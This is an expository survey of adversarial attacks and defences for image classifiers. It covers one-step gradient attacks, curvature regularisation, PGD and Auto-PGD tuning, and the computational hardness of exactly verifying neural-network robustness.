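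This case arises in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a method for training classifiers on images without labels. The usual loss can't be computed without a true class, so the method looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, measured by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction. This divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero, and the best small perturbation is the top eigenvector of its Hessian, scaled to length ε.

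For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries. Miyato and colleagues avoid computing them by using power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector v and repeatedly replaces it with Hv, rescaled to length one. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and v starts halfway between the two eigenvectors, its angle to the top one falls from 45 degrees to 14 after one iteration and 3.6 after two. Hv can be approximated without computing H because the gradient is zero at zero perturbation. For small ξ, Hv is therefore close to the gradient at ξv, divided by ξ, and each iteration takes one backpropagation.

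A single power iteration was enough for good results. This is probably partly because, with K classes, this Hessian has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so with ten classes one multiplication removes all but at most nine of the 3,072 directions. Choosing the direction this way also improved training compared with using random perturbations of the same length. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, a small convolutional network had a test error of 14.87% with one power iteration and 18.56% with random perturbations.

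An eigenvector and its negative have the same δᵀHδ, so the quadratic model doesn't determine which one increases the divergence more. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore evaluates the divergence at both and keeps the one with the larger value. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) applies this construction to classifying radio signals.

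The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is rarely exactly zero, but the second-order term also matters when the gradient is small. The curvature gain λ₁ε²/2 is larger than the first-order gain ε‖g‖ once the perturbation size ε exceeds 2‖g‖/λ₁.

### A bound that tolerates kinks

The constant β has two drawbacks. It describes the fastest change of the gradient anywhere, which may be much faster than the change near x, and it doesn't exist for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at kinks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, replace it with the change that an attack actually meets. Let f be a network's output, with the sign of f as the predicted class, and let g now be the gradient of f at x. The linear estimate predicts that the step ηg/‖g‖² changes f by η. Their lemma bounds the error of that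 prediction:

|f(x + ηg/‖g‖²) − f(x) − η| ≤ |η|ρ,

where ρ is the largest value of ‖∇f(x + δ) − g‖/‖g‖ over all δ no longer than the step.

The proof again follows the straight path. At each point, the slope of f along the path equals η plus an error of at most |η|ρ, and integrating the slope gives the result. If the gradient changes by at most 10% within the step's length, the output changes by between 90% and 110% of the prediction. By the same reasoning, no other step of that length can increase the output by more than 110% of the gradient step's predicted change, so the gradient step achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of the best possible gain. In general, this fraction is at least (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

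### Networks with random weights

To fool a classifier with one step, the gradient has to stay roughly constant as far as the decision boundary. Bubeck and colleagues prove that it does for most two-layer networks with random weights. Their network computes

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k,

where k is the number of neurons, ψ is the activation function, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The weight vectors wᵢ have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, and the input has length √d.

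Three magnitudes settle the matter.

- **The output is of order one.** Each wᵢ·x has variance 1, so f adds up k terms of order one with random signs and divides the sum by √k.
- **The gradient's length is of order one.** It is the same kind of sum, over weight vectors whose lengths are close to one.
- **The curvature is about 1/√d.** The second derivative in a fixed direction u contains the factors (wᵢ·u)², which are about 1/d. The most curved direction of all is steeper by a factor of about √d, because the maximum runs over a set of directions whose effective number grows exponentially with d.

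Because the curvature is so small, the gradient changes substantially only over distances comparable to the length of the input, √d. The decision boundary is much closer. The output and its slope are both of order one, so a step whose length does not grow with d can bring the output to zero. For d = 3,072, the input has length 55, and a step of length 1 changes the gradient by about 2%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

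This argument assumes a smooth activation. For ReLU, the second derivative doesn't exist at the kinks, so the proof bounds the change in the gradient directly and treats very short distances separately. With ReLU, the direction a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k, which is the same for every input, would also work in place of the gradient.

Two later papers relax the assumptions about width and architecture.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width. That limit had left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks might be more robust than narrower ones, which their theorem rules out. They prove that f is nearly linear along the gradient, but not throughout a neighbourhood. To do this, they split the random weights into the part that determines the gradient's coefficients and an independent remainder, then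 work out how f(x) and the output after the step vary together. A result along this one line is enough to prove that the step changes the sign of f, but not that it is the best step of its length.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) extend the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Their argument uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability for suitable constants a and C: the output at x is at most a in size, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a radius of 2a/C. Within that radius, the slope along the original gradient is therefore at least 2C/3, so a step of length 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. The third fact is the hardest to prove, and for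 it they bound how much a random convolution can stretch any input.

| Theorem | Network | Activation | Width | Probability that one step flips the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth case | Two layers | Not constant, with a bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate | From a constant to nearly exponential in d | At least 1 − γ, for a step length proportional to √log(1/γ) |
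| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU case | Two layers | ReLU | From about d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) | As above |
| Montanari and Wu | Two layers, with an extension to deeper fully connected networks | Continuous, not constant, with an almost everywhere continuous slope of at most polynomial growth | Any width that grows without limit as d grows | Tends to 1 |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, with a fixed number of layers | Twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU | Channels may not increase too much from layer to layer | At least 0.95 |

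The steps in all four cases are shorter than the input by a factor of roughly √d. Daniely and Mehalel point out that this step size is essentially the smallest possible, because fooling even a random linear classifier takes a perturbation of that size.

These theorems apply to networks before training, whose weights are drawn independently of a fixed input. This independence makes the random terms cancel. Training makes the weights depend on the data. It can push the outputs far from zero, so that the boundary is further away, and it can make many small curvatures add up to a large one. Bubeck and colleagues mention as a counterexample that networks trained on FGSM examples can resist one gradient step and still fail against several. They describe explaining this theoretically as an open challenge.

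Montanari and Wu cite one theorem about trained two-layer ReLU networks. It assumes that the trained network classifies every training example correctly and that there are at most √d training examples. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that limit is about 55, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Whether one step is nearly optimal on a realistic trained network therefore has to be measured.

### Curvature in trained networks

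In a ReLU network the second derivatives of the logits are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the exact Hessian can miss most of the bending that an attack encounters. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead compare gradients a short distance h apart:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h.

They used this to estimate the eigenvalues for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Only a few eigenvalues were large. Fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples from DeepFool reduced them sharply.

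The fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between the network's accuracy against one-step and 20-step attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM, which takes one step, but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, the accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the gap fell from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1.

Given these numbers, Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear needs qualifying. FGSM's success shows that the linear part of the loss is often large enough to cause an error, but it doesn't show that the rest of the loss is small. The more robust network here was also the more linear one. Linearity makes a network vulnerable only when the slope is steep. If the slope is shallow, a linear network is robust, and a single step is enough to confirm it.

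Curvature also distorts estimates of the minimum distance. Suppose that the loss must rise by c to cause an error, that it is exactly quadratic, and that the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is ν > 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the smallest successful perturbation has length at least

(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

Replacing ‖g‖ with |g·u| in the same expression, where u is the unit-length top eigenvector, gives an upper bound on the true distance. With ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and |g·u| = 0.5, the linear estimate of the distance is 1. If ν = 4, the true distance is between 0.50 and 0.59, so the linear estimate overstates it by almost a factor of two.

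When the gradient points along the top eigenvector, the two bounds are equal and the gradient step is also the best step under the quadratic model. The average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.43 in the original CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped one-step attacks both by reducing the curvature and by aligning the remaining curvature more closely with the gradient.

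A second measure looks at the whole ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define γ as the largest error of the linear estimate within the budget:

γ = the maximum of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| over all allowed δ.

The best linear step comes within 2γ of the maximum loss in any norm, by the same subtraction as before. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, γ was about 10 for networks trained against one or two steps of PGD, because such training can make the loss less linear. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Networks trained against four or more steps had a γ of about 0.1 and kept about 46% accuracy against a strong attack, which reduced the accuracy of the first group to 0%. Qin and colleagues estimated γ by searching for the linear estimate's largest error with 50 gradient steps,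 so the true values may be higher.

Even networks trained to be robust can be far from linear. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measures the cosine between successive input gradients during a PGD attack. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 for a model trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained with a budget of 0.2. If the two gradients have equal lengths, these cosines correspond to relative changes in the gradient of 0.70 and 1.27. The lemma of Bubeck and colleagues would then guarantee at most 18% of the best gain for the first model and nothing for the second, but this is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual step may do much better.

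How far linearity extends also varies between models. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the linear estimate on the image features of three models that take both images and text, starting from an adversarial perturbation and moving towards an image. The relative error reached about 20% at a distance of 0.1 in Qwen2.5-VL, 1 in LLaVA-1.5 and 5 in InternVL3. They measured features, not the loss, so these distances don't translate directly into attack budgets, but a budget that is small for one model may not be small for another.

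### Training that penalises curvature

If curvature causes the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks, training a network to have lower curvature should narrow the gap. This training should also show whether low curvature causes robustness or is only correlated with it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with CURE, which adds the penalty ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² to the training loss. Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length one, chosen because the loss tends to curve most in directions close to the gradient. Fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-18 with CURE for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) raised its accuracy against 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, at a budget of 8/255. Training on PGD examples gave 43.7%. Low curvature thus brings much of the benefit of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples, though the penalty may also reduce the gradient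 itself.

Further attacks suggest that the improvement did not come from hiding the gradients. On a larger network, CURE's accuracy was 41.4% against 20 steps and 41.1% against 100. An attack that used no gradients was less effective than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Qin and colleagues later attacked a published CURE network and found 39.8% accuracy against 20 sign steps and 37.6% against their strongest attack. Neither paper gives CURE's accuracy against a single step, so these results concern the gap between shorter and longer attacks.

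Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularisation penalises both γ and the predicted change |g·δ| at the point where the linear estimate is worst. The sum of the two terms limits how far the loss can rise there. Replacing a strong attack with a stronger one that searched separately for each wrong class lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 2.18 points, and that of a comparable network with ordinary adversarial training by 5.64. Some of this difference may come from the choice of target classes, since both attacks already took many steps.

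A cleaner comparison gives both methods the same number of gradient steps during training. With two steps per image, ordinary adversarial training gave 0% accuracy against the strongest attack, and penalising γ gave 44.5%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the regularised network needed two steps per image and 7 hours of training, compared with 30 steps and 36 hours for adversarial training. Its accuracy was 47.0% against perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255, both methods were near 6%, and the regularised network classified far fewer clean images correctly.

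You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, take a less direct route. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its second derivative in any direction of logit space is at most ½. If a perturbation changes the logits by Δz, then

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + Δz·∇_zL + ‖Δz‖²/4,

where ∇_zL is the gradient with respect to the logits. Training on the right-hand side penalises large changes in the logits. The bound is quadratic in the logits and not in the pixels, so it holds however sharply the network curves as a function of its input. The trained networks nevertheless had generally smaller top eigenvalues of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

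You and Lee added this loss to nine training methods and raised accuracy against 10-step PGD in eight of them. The exception was FGSM training with random starting points, where accuracy fell from 47.3% to 43.0%. They suggest that this method's poor adversarial examples led the new loss to smooth the wrong regions.

The results omit single-step attacks but include a longer version of PGD, with 50 steps and ten restarts. With the new loss used throughout training, the difference between the 10-step and longer attacks shrank for eight of the nine methods, in one case from 2.3 points to 1.3. The difference between 10-step PGD and the four-attack ensemble of Croce and Hein grew for seven of the nine. That ensemble maximises a different loss function and includes an attack that uses no gradients. A flatter loss seems to make extra steps less necessary, but it doesn't correct for an attack that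 maximises the wrong function.

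## Repeating the step: projection, step size and restarts

If the gradient changes within the budget, an attacker can take a short step, compute the gradient at the new point and step again. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way. It is called descent because optimisation usually aims to lower a function, but attackers use it to raise the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

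### The algorithm

PGD takes a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps. Mądry and colleagues run it as follows.

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ uniformly at random from the ball.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + δ.
3. Add the best linear step of size α for the norm, which is α sign(g) under ℓ∞ and αg/‖g‖₂ under ℓ2.
4. Project, which means replacing δ with the nearest allowed perturbation.
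5. Go back to line 2 until the steps run out.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and then clips the pixels to their valid range. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks any δ longer than ε to length ε. PGD with a single step of size ε from δ = 0 is the same as FGSM. A run could stop as soon as the model makes a mistake, but Doldo and colleagues note that the standard implementations in three popular software libraries don't check for this, so they carry out every step. With restarts, an evaluator runs the whole procedure from several random starts and counts an input as robust only if every run fails.

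Extra steps make the attack stronger even against networks trained to resist it. With a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

### Two starts, two local maxima

PGD only moves uphill on the loss, so its starting point can determine which local maximum it reaches. This happens in the three-class example where FGSM moved to the wrong corner. The true class has a logit of 0, class A has −1 + δ₁ + δ₂ and class B has −3 + 5δ₁ − 5δ₂, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. The table shows two runs with α = 0.1.

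| Step | Run from the centre | Loss | Run from (0.1, −0.2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.35 | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.44 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.40 | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.66 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.47 | (0.3, −0.4) | 1.09 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.54 | (0.4, −0.4) | 1.41 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.63 | (0.4, −0.4) | 1.41 |

The first run ends at the same corner as FGSM, where the model is still correct. In the second run, the model predicts class B from step 2 onwards. At both final corners the gradient points out of the square, so projection cancels any further step. Both corners are local maxima, so more steps would not move the first run to the better one.

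In this example, the second pixel rises if δ₂ is greater than about 0.67δ₁ − 0.07 and falls otherwise, and no run crosses that line. About 42% of random starts lie below it and lead to class B. A single random start fails 58% of the time, five all fail 6.6% of the time, and ten all fail 0.4% of the time. If a share q of starts leads to an adversarial example, an attacker needs about 3/q restarts for a 95% chance of finding one, or about 3,000 if q is one in a thousand.

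Restarts are less useful when different starting points produce nearly identical logits. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes earlier work suggesting that this can happen with random starts, so that even many restarts give similar results. One remedy is to spend the first few steps of each run pushing the logits in a random direction before trying to raise the loss.

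### The landscape study of 2017

To compare local maxima of the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. They used both ordinary and adversarially trained networks and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers.

The runs ended at different points. These were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

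From these measurements, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a standard security guarantee covers only attackers with limited computing power.

The measurements don't rule out higher maxima that are hard to reach. If each start had a 3 in 100,000 chance of leading to one, the experiment would still have had a 5% chance of missing it. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist but expect first-order methods to have trouble finding them.

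Starts that reach similar losses can still produce different outcomes, because a small difference in loss can change the label of an image near the decision boundary. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that 40 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network to 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20 starts. With 100 steps and 20 starts, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

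For networks trained in other ways, the starting point can matter far more. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit squeezing, a training method that penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| PGD settings | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
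| 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

For a network trained with a related method, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs on single images. On some images, only rare starts reached a high loss. The narrow range that Mądry and colleagues observed is therefore a property of the networks they studied and may not hold for others. These results also show that one PGD run with default settings can be a poor substitute for the strongest first-order attack. They don't refute the conjecture about first-order attacks, since PGD itself found the higher losses.

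### A convergence guarantee for random networks

The theory for smooth, non-concave functions guarantees only a point with a small gradient, which may be a saddle point. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, prove something stronger for a particular kind of network. With high probability, projected gradient ascent gets close to a true local maximum in a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/α. The theorem makes these assumptions:

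- The network has two layers, with the smooth activation log(1 + exp(a)) in place of ReLU.
- Its weights are random, as they are before training, and its width is at least of order d^2.5, where d is the number of inputs.
- The loss is the squared error, and the error stays away from zero throughout the ball.
- The ℓ2 budget is at most of order 1/(log m)², where m is the width, and the step size is smaller still.

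The proof has two stages. Inside the ball, the gradient is never zero, so each step raises the loss and the run soon reaches the surface. Once there, the run can stall only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that every such point is a local maximum or minimum, not a saddle point, and that a random start keeps the run away from the minima.

The final distance to the maximum is of order √α, and the number of steps is of order 1/α². Halving that distance means dividing α by four, which can take 16 times as many steps. If the step size shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate once the run is near the maximum, the run converges to it.

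When the budget is small enough, the surface has only one local maximum, which is also the global one. This is expected because the gradient barely changes within a ball that small, and a linear function has a single maximum on an ℓ2 ball. The guarantee is therefore strongest at budgets where a single gradient step would already do well.

The theorem also requires networks far wider than those used in practice. Ignoring constants, d^2.5 is about 17 million neurons for MNIST and 500 million for CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights either. When Deng and colleagues started PGD near local minima of the loss on an MNIST network, PGD escaped easily in the early epochs of adversarial training but had much more difficulty doing so after many epochs.

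### Steps that are too short or too long

If the steps are too short, the attack can end before the perturbation reaches the full budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM on two cybersecurity datasets. Ten such steps can change an input value by at most 0.1, whatever the budget. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD was stronger than FGSM. A random start may also put a pixel at the wrong edge of its range, 2ε from the correct edge, so the steps should add up to at least 2ε.

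Steps that are too long overshoot, and under an ℓ∞ budget the overshooting doesn't correct itself near a maximum, because the sign step moves each pixel by α however small its gradient entry has become. Suppose changing two pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by δ₁ − (δ₂ − 0.3)², with a budget of 1. The maximum is at (1, 0.3). An attack that starts from the centre with α = 0.25 raises δ₁ to 1 and keeps it there. It moves δ₂ to 0.25, then to 0.5, and alternates between those two values for as long as it runs.

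Scaling the step by the gradient's size avoids part of this problem. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) finds that raw gradient steps give lower robust accuracy than sign steps early in an attack on a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Reducing α during the run also helps. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports that the usual fixed-step settings were suboptimal for every model and dataset tested over a year.

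### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to choose its own step sizes, so that the user sets only the number of steps. It begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and reduces it when progress slows. At each step it first computes the ordinary PGD update z from the current point x_k, and then moves to

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})),

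where P is projection. The last term is momentum, which repeats a quarter of the previous move and so damps sudden changes of direction.

At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first period lets the attack explore the ball, and the shorter later ones let it refine what it has found. APGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

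- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step, the search returns to the best point found so far. In the two-pixel example above, only every second step of the cycle raises the loss, so the first condition would apply. Ignoring momentum, the search would return to δ₂ = 0.25 with a step of 0.125. That step is still too long, but after a second halving δ₂ would reach 0.3125, much closer to the maximum at 0.3.

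Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. For each model, they compared APGD with the best of the six, which amounts to tuning PGD separately for every model. They made this comparison for three losses: cross-entropy, the logit margin, and a rescaled margin called the difference of logits ratio.

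| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six | Average robust accuracy, strongest single PGD version | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The average improvement is one or two percentage points, so a well-chosen fixed step size does nearly as well on most models. APGD removes the need to find that step size, and a poor choice can make the attack much weaker. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, using cross-entropy, PGD without momentum reduced accuracy to 67.4% with steps of ε/10 and to 57.3% with steps of 2ε. APGD reduced it to 62.0%, so the longest steps worked better here. In most of the other cases where APGD did clearly worse, it was also compared with PGD using the longest steps. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences make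 the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent, and that PGD with very long steps then works as an informed random search.

They also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes. The loss levelled off early except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their four-attack ensemble includes two versions of APGD, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses APGD for evaluation.

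*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that, like APGD, is first-order. It keeps APGD's rules for the step size but replaces its momentum. At each step, it adds a multiple of the previous search direction to the gradient, then takes the sign of the sum. The multiple depends on how much the gradient has just changed. With five restarts each, the new attack succeeded more often than APGD on 63 of 64 robust models. On about three quarters of the models, a single run from the centre did at least as well as APGD with five restarts.

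The margins were small, however. On the 17 models for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the difference ranged from 0.21 points in APGD's favour to 1.01 points against it. PGD is therefore not strictly the strongest first-order attack, but the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues is a fairly good approximation for adversarially trained networks. Agreement between first-order attacks is weak evidence about the true worst case, since they may all miss the same maxima.

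### Stopping when the search repeats itself

A fixed step size lets an evaluator tell when further steps are pointless. Without momentum, each PGD step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this must eventually happen because the run can reach only a finite number of points. For example, if the run starts from the centre with α = ε/4, each pixel's change can take only nine values.

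Doldo and colleagues used this to stop PGD early. Their program stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation it visits, and ends the run when a fingerprint recurs or the model makes a mistake. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, it gave the same robust accuracy as full PGD on each of the 12 defended models they tested.

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in total steps |
|---|---|---|
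| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | Under 2% for two models, about 96% for the other two |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% |

On most of the ImageNet models, when PGD failed to find an adversarial example for an image, the run typically entered a cycle within 100 steps, so the remaining 900 or so would only have repeated earlier ones. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every model. A cycle doesn't rule out an adversarial example elsewhere in the ball.

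All the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed were on the boundary of the ball, and many had length two, like the one in the two-pixel example. In one such cycle on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7, so the sign flipped at every step for about 15% of the pixels and stayed the same for the other 85%.

Stopping early also frees steps for restarts. With 500 total steps per image, restarting from a new random point after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points across seven CIFAR models. Restarts had a far larger effect on the logit-squeezing network, so how much they help depends heavily on the model.

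Doldo and colleagues also report that plain PGD beat APGD on five of these seven models, by up to 11 points. This result needs caution. For one of the models, they report 69.35% accuracy under APGD, while Croce and Hein reported 61.47% with the same budget, loss and number of steps. The two papers' PGD figures for that model agree to within 0.2 points, so the difference probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD. It is large enough to reverse the comparison on that model.

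### Alignment of successive gradients

An attack's path contains more information than its result, and researchers have asked whether it could help assess robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* records 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 and another with 0.2. Successive gradients at the first step were much better aligned in the network trained with the smaller budget.

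The network with the poorly aligned gradients was more robust. Against attacks with a budget of 0.2, it kept 68.24% accuracy, compared with 8.35% for the other network. Their average losses along the attack path were similar, ending within 0.052 of each other. The paper concludes that neither smooth paths nor aligned gradients indicate robustness.

The comparison of losses is weaker than it looks because the plotted paths use a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks are almost equally robust (72.98% and 75.26% accuracy), so similar losses are unsurprising. The alignment result is more informative because the cosines differ greatly despite the similar robustness, but it comes from one small architecture and one dataset.

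Alignment also need not track robustness, because alignment depends on how much the gradient turns along the path, while robustness depends on whether the loss can rise far enough to change the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, the cosine is exactly 1 at every step, whether or not the margin is large enough to withstand every perturbation within the budget.

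## How close gradient attacks come to the true worst case

A complete verifier can compute the true worst case if the network is small enough, which lets us measure how far gradient attacks fall short of it. On such networks, the smallest perturbations that good attacks find are on average roughly 2% to 12% larger than the true minimum. Their estimates of robust accuracy are off by a fraction of a percentage point to almost ten points.

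### Why the exact problem is hard

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε of a given input is NP-complete. Their proof extends a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues about linear properties of ReLU networks. NP-completeness means that a proposed adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it, and that a fast method for deciding whether one exists for any network and input could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

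The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, each variable is true or false, and each clause joins three variables or their negations, as in "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true, and this is a standard NP-complete problem. One way to build the network is to give it an input xᵢ for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true, and to add up these terms:

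- For each clause, a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "A or B or not C" this is ReLU(x_C − x_A − x_B).
- For each variable, ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The total T is zero exactly where the inputs form an assignment that satisfies every clause. If no such assignment exists, T is at least 1 everywhere, because moving the inputs to values between 0 and 1 raises the variable terms by at least as much as it lowers the term for any failed clause. Suppose T is the logit of the true class and the other class has a constant logit of ½. If every input starts at 0.5 and ε is 0.5, the attack can move each input to any value from 0 to 1. An adversarial example then exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

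Gradient attacks also fail on this network. At an assignment that fails a single clause, T equals 1 and no small change to the inputs lowers it, so the attack stalls there even if another assignment solves the puzzle.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems built on the same idea. The set contains 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles with up to 100 variables, and each network has one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. Because the answers are known in advance, the puzzles can expose bugs in verifiers.

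NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and training may never produce such networks. Marro and Lombardi point out that they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely those networks are to arise. They also prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, choosing weights that make a network robust on even one input is harder than attacking it. They suggest this as one reason new defences so often fail.

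### Turning each ReLU into a switch

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is linear, so finding the lowest margin within an ℓ∞ budget is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Solving one linear program for every pattern and taking the lowest margin gives the true worst case.

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by δ, with a budget of 1, and the margin is

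m = 0.5 + 0.4δ − 3 ReLU(δ − 0.5).

The ReLU is off when δ is at most 0.5, and the lowest margin there is 0.1, at δ = −1. When the ReLU is on, the lowest margin is −0.6, at δ = 1, so the true worst case is a misclassification. PGD from the centre moves to δ = −1, where the answer is still correct. Only the quarter of random starts above 0.5 lead to the adversarial example.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so verifiers try to avoid listing them all. One approach is mixed-integer programming, which solves linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use it as follows. Let a be a ReLU's input, r its output and s a switch that must be 0 or 1. If a always lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are

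r ≥ 0, r ≥ a, r ≤ us, r ≤ a − l(1 − s).

When s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = a. When s = 0, the first and third force r = 0. In each case the other two constraints rule out only values of a with the wrong sign, so the encoding is exact.

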